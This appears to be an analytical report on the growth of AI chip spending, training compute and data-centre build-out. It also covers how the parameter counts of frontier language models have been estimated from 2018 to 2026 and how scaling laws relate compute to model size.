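Epoch AI's figures for spending on each chip make it possible to separate the effect of higher spending from that of better performance per dollar. The table uses constant 2025 dollars:

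| | First quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per quarter | 16x ($3.8 billion to $60 billion) | 2.7x ($22 billion to $60 billion) |
| Performance per dollar | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| Computing power sold per quarter | 40x | 6.6x |
| Share of the growth due to spending | 75% | 52% |

The shares in the last row are calculated with logarithms because the factors multiply (for the first period, ln 16 / ln 40 = 0.75). Over the whole period, higher spending was clearly the main cause of growth. Since the start of 2024, it has accounted for only about half, because that period includes the whole switch from Hopper to Blackwell chips. At the long-run rates, with computing power growing 2.5x a year and performance per dollar about 1.5x, spending would account for 56% of the growth.

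Dividing the growth in computing power by chip count instead of spending attributes more of it to better chips. Nvidia and Google together sold 2.7 times as many chips in the third quarter of 2025 as two years earlier, with eight times the total computing power, so the number of chips explains about half of that growth. Newer chips are much faster but also cost more, so buyers have to pay for better chips as well as for more of them. The split by spending is therefore more useful for a forecast that depends on budgets.

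*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used a separate dataset of 500 large systems. It found that the performance of AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months, while their hardware cost doubled every year. Higher spending therefore accounts for about three-quarters of that growth too.

### Capital spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta buy a large part of the world's AI chips. Their combined capital spending was about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists spending plans for 2026 of $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. These total $720–740 billion, about 1.8 times the 2025 figure.

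Fitzgerald also notes that the $210 billion the four companies spent in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% of their 2024 total, which was therefore about $250 billion. This means their spending grew about 1.6x in 2025 and will grow about 1.8x in 2026 if they keep to their plans. This small acceleration may already be over. The companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so their plans leave at most $225 billion for the last quarter, only slightly more than they spent in the third.

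Capital spending is a rough measure of computing power because it includes buildings, power equipment and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Some of the increase in spending reflects higher prices, such as those caused by the memory shortage.

Nvidia's sales have accelerated more clearly. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 2.0 times the $57 billion it reported a year earlier. Data-centre revenue grew 2.1 times to $107.6 billion. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and then settled at growth of about 70% a year, so the latest growth is well above the recent norm.

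Nvidia expects its revenue growth to slow. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, 12% more than in the last one. At 12% a quarter, revenue would grow about 1.6x in a year. For the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, Nvidia expects revenue to grow about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

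### Training compute

Training compute for a single frontier model has grown faster than total computing power. Epoch AI reports on its dashboard that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. For a wider range of models, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4x a year since 2010, so the pace has been fairly steady.

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or using faster ones. Epoch AI measured all three for leading models since 2018, a period in which training compute grew about 4.2x a year. For the faster growth since 2020, Epoch AI has a separate estimate of how quickly training runs have lengthened. If chip speed improved at the same rate as before, the number of chips has to account for the rest:

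| | Since 2018 | Since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.7x a year | about 2.5x a year (the remainder) |
| Longer runs | 1.5x a year | 1.4x a year |
| Faster chips | 1.4x a year | 1.4x a year (assumed) |
| Training compute | 4.2x a year | 5x a year |

The three factors in the first column multiply to only 3.6 because Epoch AI does not have all three numbers for every model. Of the growth they explain, more chips account for about 40%, longer runs for a third and faster chips for about a quarter. In the second column, more chips account for well over half. The 2.5x there is a remainder that also includes any gains from narrower number formats and from running chips closer to their peak speed, so it is probably a little too high for the number of chips alone.

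The cost of training has grown about 3.5x a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. Training compute has grown about 5x a year, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much of it each year, which roughly matches the improvement in price-performance. At 5x a year, training compute grows about 3,000-fold in five years, compared with about sixfold if budgets were fixed.

The growth is also uneven from model to model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in 2025, than for GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern.

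OpenAI seems to have reached about that level a year later. Our World in Data, a research website that uses Epoch AI's database, gives 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. This is the highest estimate for any model and about a hundred times the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The figure of 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations can be roughly checked against the reported hardware. OpenAI said that Astra was its largest training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, identified them as Blackwell chips. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 such chips would need about 110 days to perform that many operations, or about 55 days at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed.

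Both are believable, so the estimate is consistent with what OpenAI has said, but quite different estimates would be too. A two-month run at 30% of 16-bit speed gives 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a four-month run at 50% of 8-bit speed gives 2.6 × 10²⁷. It seems reasonable to treat the published figure as right to within a factor of about three.

Astra may also not be the largest training run. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading models, have no compute estimate, so their rank is unknown. The seven models with the highest estimates come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google.

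Individual training runs can still grow even if growth in the world's total computing power slows. Astra's 100,000 chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next.

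### What could slow the build-out

Electric power is a constraint. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year. The largest system in early 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed 300 megawatts, and the largest sites are now approaching a gigawatt. AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

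**Construction** of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years, so capacity for the end of 2028 has to be under construction by about the end of 2026. Developers can't respond quickly if demand is higher than expected. Building the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Texas employs more than 5,000 people, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that 100 gigawatts would take about 417,000 at that rate. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, so higher pay could probably attract enough of them for the next few years.

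So far, construction has not slowed the growth of the largest sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year. SpaceX's Colossus 2 holds the current record, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes it, the record would grow only about 2.2x a year until then.

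Delays already affect spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. The shortage of HBM has a similar effect, since chip companies can't ship processors without memory. Such shortages also raise prices, and Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% in 2026.

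**Finance** may matter more than any of these by the end of the decade. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep expanding. Epoch AI also expects the world's AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. If spending is $1 trillion in 2027 and keeps growing 1.7x a year, it will reach nearly $5 trillion in 2030. Lenders and shareholders would have to expect very large profits to fund that.

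Longer training runs will probably stop contributing to growth as well. Because hardware and algorithms keep improving, a developer that starts later can overtake one that started a very long run earlier. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile for this reason, and that leading developers will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Without longer runs, growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x, unless developers add chips faster.

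### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's dashboard describes the growth in training compute, costs and data centres as "set to continue through 2030". Its May 2026 newsletter gives a reason for doubt unrelated to power or construction. Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing faster than the industry as a whole, which they can do only by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* show Anthropic's spending on computing growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, far faster than capital spending at the big cloud companies.

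In the newsletter's example, the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and expand theirs 4x a year while the total grows 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that, they can't grow faster than the industry. For them to keep growing 4x a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

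The two positions are closer than they seem, because five years from the end of 2025 is the end of 2030. But the calculation assumes that total computing power keeps tripling every year. Sales are growing 2.5x a year, so the total will soon grow less than 3x a year. If the two companies keep growing 4x a year, they will reach the limit set by the total earlier than calculated.

OpenAI's spending plans suggest an earlier slowdown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the company's reported spending projections up to 2030 and assumes that computing power per dollar will keep improving at its past rate. It projects that OpenAI's computing power for research and training will grow at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Companies have raised their spending plans since the paper's 2025 projection.

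Earlier predictions of a slowdown are a reason for caution. According to UKTIN's *Omdia*, the research firm Omdia expected growth in AI chip sales to slow sharply after 2026 and the market to reach $151 billion in 2029. Nvidia's data-centre business alone took in 71% of that amount in the latest quarter. Omdia may still be right about when growth slows, but its forecast of the market's size was far too low.

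A slowdown in training compute around 2028 to 2030 seems more likely than not, given how much spending would have to rise to prevent one. The table shows the growth rates so far, as yearly factors:

| Quantity | Earlier period | Recent period | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 6x (2023) | 2.5x (since 2024) | Falling |
| Total computing power of all AI chips sold | 3x (2025) | about 2.7x (2026, if sales grow 2.5x) | Falling |
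| Performance per dollar | about 1.4x (older estimate) | about 1.5x (2023–2025) | Steady |
| Capital spending of the four companies | 1.6x (2025) | 1.8x (2026 plans) | Rising slightly |
| Nvidia's AI or data-centre sales | about 1.7x (after the 2023 surge) | 2.1x (year to October 2026) | Rising |
| Largest single system or site | 2.5x (supercomputers, 2019–2025) | 3.3x (data centres, since August 2024) | Rising |
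| Length of frontier training runs | 1.5x (since 2018) | 1.4x (since 2020) | Steady |
| Training compute | 4.4x (notable models, since 2010) | 5x (frontier language models, since 2020) | Steady |

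## How large frontier models have been, from 2018 to 2026

The leading language models grew about 15,000-fold in five years, from 117 million parameters for GPT-1 in 2018 to a reported 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 in 2023. The leading models of 2024 were probably several times smaller than GPT-4. Sizes have risen again since 2025, and the largest open model (one whose weights anyone can download) now has 2.8 trillion parameters. Training compute has grown much faster than parameter count.

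OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so much of the record comes from leaks and estimates. In the table, "disclosed" means the figure came from the developer or its owner, "reported" means it came from a leak or unnamed sources, and "guessed" means an outsider inferred it.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | Disclosed |
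| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Reported |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | Guessed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | Guessed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | unknown, probably larger than GPT-4 | Guessed |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 2025 | 3 trillion | Disclosed (by Elon Musk) |
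| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Disclosed |
| Claude Mythos | April 2026 | perhaps close to 10 trillion | Guessed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | about 4.7 trillion | Guessed |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Disclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | unknown | – |
| xAI models in training | April 2026 | 6 trillion and 10 trillion | Disclosed (by Musk) |
| ByteDance model in training | August 2026 | up to 10 trillion | Reported |

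### The jump to GPT-3 and the parameter gap

Most of the early growth in model size came between GPT-1 and GPT-3, and growth had slowed a lot before models began to shrink. GPT-3 had 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, so size grew almost 40x a year. GPT-4 came out two years and nine months after GPT-3 and was about ten times as large, which is growth of 2.3x a year.

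*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in a broader dataset of 238 notable AI systems of all kinds. Before 2018, size grew about 1.3x a year. A single trend for 2018 to 2022 gives growth of about 8x a year, but it fits poorly because the models fell into two groups. Those with fewer than 20 billion parameters grew about 3x a year, while those with more than 70 billion had no identifiable trend. The upper group began with GPT-3, which was ten times as large as any earlier language model, and the later models in the group were similar in size.

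Very few models had between 20 and 70 billion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues simulated steady growth in model size with random scatter and found that a gap this wide would appear by chance about once in 100,000 tries. For language models alone, it would appear 2% of the time.

One explanation they favoured is hardware. A single server of the time could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. A larger model had to be split across several servers, which took a lot of engineering work, and a team that had done this work had little reason to stop at 30 billion. Their other explanation is that teams that wanted to beat GPT-3 built models about as large, while everyone else built much cheaper ones.

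They weren't confident in either explanation. Developers they corresponded with had not named the training threshold as a major factor, although the research group EleutherAI said it kept a model to 20 billion parameters partly so that it would run on one GPU. If the hardware explanation is right, memory made some sizes more attractive than others but didn't set a maximum.

Villalobos and colleagues expected the gap to close within a couple of years. Developers have since released models in that range, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. That model isn't a strict test of the prediction, because the dataset included only the largest model in each paper and Qwen 3 also comes in a 235-billion-parameter version.

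### Estimating GPT-4o's size from its speed and price

Open models such as Llama 3.3 are part of the evidence for shrinkage in 2024. For closed models, Erdil had to work from what customers could observe:

| Model | Output speed per user (tokens per second) | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 100–150 | $10 |
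| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

A model's speed helps indicate its size because the chips reread the weights for every new token. A company can use one reading to produce tokens for many users at once. But in a mixture of experts, those tokens go to different experts, so the chips read nearly all the weights.

By a rough calculation, eight H100s can give each user 100 tokens per second from a model of at most 270 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each. Together the chips can read about 27 terabytes per second, and they have to read the weights 100 times per second, so the weights can take up at most 270 gigabytes. GPT-4, at its reported size, would take up 1,800 gigabytes. OpenAI could have spread it over many more chips, but each token would have cost more and the slower links between servers would have caused delays.

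Erdil used a more detailed model of the same kind. He assumed that an H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, costs $3 an hour to use. He calculated what a million tokens would cost at each speed, for GPT-4 and for scaled-down versions of it. He concluded that OpenAI would need a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size to serve GPT-4o comfortably at over 100 tokens per second and make a reasonable profit at $10 per million tokens. An eighth of 1.8 trillion is 225 billion, which he rounded to 200 billion. He wrote that this could easily be off by a factor of two, so the range is about 100 to 400 billion.

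Erdil's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 400 billion parameters, is less certain. With very good engineering, Anthropic might have been able to serve a model as large as GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money. Erdil assumed that Anthropic wanted a profit, so he concluded that the model was considerably smaller. He also considered how little Sonnet slowed down in long conversations.

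Both estimates depend on profit margins that only the companies know, and on GPT-4's size, which has been reported but not confirmed. If GPT-4 had 1.2 trillion parameters instead of 1.8 trillion, an eighth of it would be 150 billion.

Prices have since become weak evidence of a model's total size. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, the same price Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but K3 is seven times as large as Erdil's estimate for Sonnet. Newer hardware is part of the reason. K3 is also very sparse, and when a scale-up system is large enough to hold a sparse model and serve many users at once, the cost of a token depends much more on the model's active parameters than on its total parameters.

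### Estimating size from what a model knows

A model's size can also be estimated from how many facts it can recall, without using hardware or prices. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity, such as the year a little-known institution was founded. A model can't work out such a fact by reasoning, so it has to store it, and each parameter can store only a few bits. Across 93 open models of known size, every tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then used the scores of closed models to estimate their sizes. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters.

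Li's estimates have a 90% range of about a factor of three in each direction. His central estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. For Claude Fable 5 it is 3.5 trillion, with a range of 1.1 to 11 trillion. The uncertainty for models this large is greater than these ranges indicate, because only two of the open models he used for comparison had more than about a trillion parameters.

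Refusals also distort the estimates. The estimate is about 890 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the newer model declining to answer more often, which lowers its score, rather than to a smaller model. He therefore treats estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

Li's scores also suggest that models shrank in 2024. They correspond to about 630 billion parameters for GPT-4 and about 390 billion for GPT-4o. These figures are only just compatible with the others, since the first is about a third of GPT-4's reported size and the second is about twice Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o. Li's scores suggest that GPT-4o had more than half of GPT-4's parameters, while Erdil's estimate puts it at about a ninth. The evidence that models shrank in 2024 is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they shrank.

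*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates the minimum number of parameters a model must have from how accurately it can continue famous texts, such as religious works and classic novels, which nearly every model sees in training. More accurate continuations imply a higher minimum. By this measure, some developers' closed models have grown a lot from one generation to the next, while other developers' models seem to have stayed below a fixed size. So there may be no industry-wide trend in size.

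### Larger models return in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was an early attempt to return to larger models, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

xAI went further in the same year. Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters. According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), that is twice the size of the base model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4, which would therefore have 3 trillion. Li estimated about 2 trillion for each of them, so his method came within a factor of 1.5.

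xAI then seems to have moved to a smaller model. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports that the company finished training a 1.5-trillion-parameter model, Grok V9-Medium, and that this was about three times as large as the model it was then offering to customers. That puts the earlier model at about 500 billion. V9-Medium became the base of Grok 4.5. In July, Musk said that Grok 4.6 would have 2 trillion parameters and run almost as fast, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). So the size of xAI's models fell from 3 trillion to about 0.5 trillion and then rose to 2 trillion, all within about a year and a half.

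Chinese developers passed one trillion parameters in the same period. Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max-Preview, from September 2025, was one of the first models to do so, according to Chang (2026) in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. DeepSeek followed with V4-Pro in April 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its launch announcement (Kimi, 2026), which also says that Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. Each mixture-of-experts layer in K3 has 896 experts, of which 16 are used for each token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts K3's active parameters at 104 billion, so its sparsity, the ratio of total to active parameters, is about 27.

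Parameter counts above 3 trillion are less certain. In April 2026, Musk said xAI was training seven models at its Colossus 2 site, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5. xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 but had not done so by early December, according to 新智元.

The Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is training a model of up to 10 trillion parameters, and that it could be close in size to Anthropic's Claude Mythos (summarised in Asharq Al-Awsat, *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale*, 2026).

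That comparison and the price of Mythos are among the few public clues to its size. Anthropic charged $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, five times as much as for Claude Opus 4.6. A larger model would cost more to run, but Anthropic could also charge more because chips were scarce and it had little competition. Li's estimate of 3.5 trillion parameters for Fable 5, a model of the same class, suggests that Mythos has fewer than 10 trillion, although that figure is still within his range.

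The best starting point for estimating GPT-6 Astra's size is its training compute, estimated at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If OpenAI trained it on 45 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash, the formula for training compute gives 3.5 trillion active parameters. With 150 trillion tokens, it gives about 1 trillion. Total parameters could be many times higher in either case, so the compute estimate barely narrows down the model's total size.

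In December 2024, Erdil expected models to grow again, giving an 80% chance that most of the next generation, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He seems to have been partly right. Grok 3 was larger and GPT-4.5 probably was, but Li estimates that Claude Opus 4.1 has only about 850 billion parameters. Erdil also gave a 60% chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold in the following three years. A tenfold increase from Grok 3's 3 trillion parameters would mean 30 trillion by 2028, three times as many as any model that companies are known to be training.

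### Omdia's claim of 5% growth a year

By contrast, Omdia found in spring 2026 that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021 but only about 5% a year since then, according to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*.

Growth of 5% a year adds up to only 28% in five years. Omdia can't have started from GPT-3, because 175 billion parameters growing at that rate would have reached only about 220 billion in 2026, when several companies already offered models with over a trillion. Google's Switch Transformer, a very sparse research model from 2021, fits better, because its 1.6 trillion parameters would grow to 2 trillion in 2026 at 5% a year.

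The result depends almost entirely on the starting model. The table gives the average yearly growth factor from various models to Kimi K3, which came out a few months after Omdia's report:

| Starting model | Parameters at the start | Yearly growth to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 1.6x |
| Switch Transformer (January 2021) | 1.6 trillion | 1.1x |
| M6-10T (October 2021) | 10 trillion | 0.77x |
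| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.8 trillion (reported) | 1.1x |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 2.6x |
| GPT-3 (2020), active parameters only | 175 billion | 0.92x |

Frontier models have therefore grown slowly since 2021 if the Switch Transformer counts as one, but much faster if the comparison starts with GPT-3. The last row compares active parameters. K3 uses 104 billion per token, fewer than GPT-3, a dense model that used all 175 billion of its parameters.

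Early sparse models had already distorted the trends that Villalobos and colleagues measured. In their data, language models above 70 billion parameters seemed to shrink between 2020 and 2022, but the trend was flat without the Switch Transformer and GShard (an earlier sparse Google model with 600 billion parameters).

### A 10-trillion-parameter model from 2021

M6-10T has the largest total parameter count in that table, but a large total can mean little. The paper *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Alibaba trained the model in about ten days on 512 Nvidia V100 chips, the generation before the A100.

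The model reached 10 trillion parameters by using many small experts. Each expert consists mainly of two grids of 1,024 by 9,984 weights, or about 20 million weights in total. Each layer has 10,240 experts, which together have 209 billion weights, and the 48 layers have about 10 trillion. Doubling the number of experts would have raised the total to about 20 trillion parameters without requiring each token to pass through more experts.

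In the first stage of training, all 48 layers shared one set of weights, so the model had only about 209 billion distinct expert weights. Lin and colleagues then gave each layer its own copy and continued training, so the copies could diverge. The copying itself raised the parameter count 48-fold but did not change the model's output.

The second stage was slow because the chips didn't have enough memory for all the separate weights. Lin and colleagues kept some of the weights in the servers' ordinary memory and moved them to and from the chips, so a training step took about 180 seconds instead of 14. If the whole run took ten days and 15,000 steps, at most about a quarter of the steps could have been in this stage.

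The finished model predicted text better than Alibaba's earlier 1-trillion-parameter model after training on the same amount of data. Lin and colleagues left open whether it would be better at practical tasks. The model used very little training compute by later standards. A V100 performs at most about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 512 of them can perform no more than 5.5 × 10²² operations in ten days. Meta used about 15 times as much compute to train Llama 2 70B, which has less than a hundredth of the parameters.

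Developers could build a 10-trillion-parameter model with 2021 hardware, but they could not train one thoroughly or serve it to millions of people at a reasonable price. Total parameter counts are most useful for comparing models that companies have trained thoroughly and offer to customers, and even those comparisons should include active parameter counts.

### Size compared with training compute

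Training compute has grown faster than total parameters in every period where the two can be compared. For the early GPT models, the table uses the rough rule that each generation took a hundred times the compute of the one before. For the full period since 2020, it uses Epoch AI's trend for frontier language models.

| Period | Yearly growth in total parameters | Yearly growth in training compute |
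|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-3 (2018–2020) | about 39x | about 100x |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (2020–2023) | 2.3x | about 5x |
| GPT-3 to Kimi K3 (2020–2026) | 1.6x | about 5x |

Larger models now in training would not change the growth rate much. If the largest model at the end of 2026 had 10 trillion parameters, model size would have grown about 1.9x a year since GPT-3.

The difference was greatest when models were shrinking. Erdil gives the example of Llama 3 70B, which Meta released nine months after Llama 2 70B. The models are the same size, but Meta trained the newer one on about 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, which took roughly 7.5 times as much compute. Kimi K3 is an even clearer case because it uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3. If Moonshot AI used more compute to train K3 than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the entire increase came from processing more data.

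## How training compute and data set the size of a model

Hardware can affect model size through the training compute and the serving memory it provides. The link through training compute is fairly weak. If a developer picks the model size that makes the best use of its compute, five times as much compute leads to only about 2.2 times as many active parameters, because the rest of the compute goes into training on more data. Total parameters can grow faster if the developer also makes the model sparser.

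### The square-root rule

The formula for training compute, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Suppose that the best compromise is r tokens for each active parameter. Then:

training compute ≈ 6 × r × (active parameters)²

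active parameters ≈ √(training compute / 6r)

The number of tokens is r times the number of active parameters, so it also grows with the square root of compute. A hundred times as much compute is enough to train a model with ten times as many active parameters on ten times as many tokens.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year, which would raise active parameters 2.2x a year if r stayed the same. Faster chips contributed only about 1.4x a year to the growth in compute, which alone would have raised active parameters by 18% a year. If chip speed doubled every year instead, that figure would rise to 41%. Even a large acceleration in chip progress would therefore have a modest effect on model size through training compute.

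The value of r depends on how a model's loss responds to size and data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described it with this formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. A/N^α is the penalty for having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having too few tokens. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, making the model 1% larger reduces the first penalty by as much as making the dataset 1% smaller increases the second.

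If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every compute budget, and the square-root rule holds exactly. If α is larger, the best ratio rises with compute, and active parameters grow a little more slowly than the square root of compute.

### How the advice on size changed

Researchers estimate the best model size and amount of data for a given compute budget by training many small models and extrapolating. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about five times as large and use only about twice as much data. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

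OpenAI trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and DeepMind trained Gopher (280 billion parameters) on about 300 billion tokens each, or between one and two tokens per parameter.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trend could not continue forever, because two of their laws contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. By the standard formula, OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, which reached that range within months of their paper.

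Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best size in three ways:

- They took the training curves of models of many sizes and found which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the size of the model within each. Loss plotted against size forms a valley, and its lowest point is the best size.
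- They fitted the loss formula above to all the results.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given amount of training compute. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and training data should grow in about equal proportion. The resulting rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter.

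Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher for a model a quarter of the size. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on nearly all the other tasks. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute, but weaker evidence that the best ratio is exactly 20 tokens per parameter, because it compares only two large models.

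Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the training schedule that Kaplan and colleagues used. Training adjusts a model in large steps at first and smaller ones later, and a model does best if this schedule ends when its data run out. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model and measured the loss of shorter runs partway through it, which made those runs look worse than they should have. The distortion shrank as compute budgets grew, which would make the best model size seem to rise too steeply with compute. Kaplan and colleagues also left the parameters that encode the vocabulary out of their counts of size and compute. This omission affects small models most, and many of theirs had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained had more than 500 million.

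Chinchilla's analysis also needed a correction. For Gopher's compute budget, its loss formula gave a best size of 40 billion parameters, or 60 tokens per parameter, while its training curves gave about 22 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, reconstructed part of the data and refitted the formula. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so Chinchilla's three methods now roughly agree.

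Meta also used smaller training runs to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. Extrapolating the results to the largest model's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. Meta built a model with 405 billion parameters and trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens.

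The table applies all three sets of advice to Meta's budget:

| | Largest model in the scaling experiments | Best size grows as | Best size at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 1.5 billion | compute^0.73 | more than 10 trillion | less than 0.1 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 16 billion | about compute^0.5 | about 560 billion | about 20 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16 billion | compute^0.47 | 402 billion | 41 |

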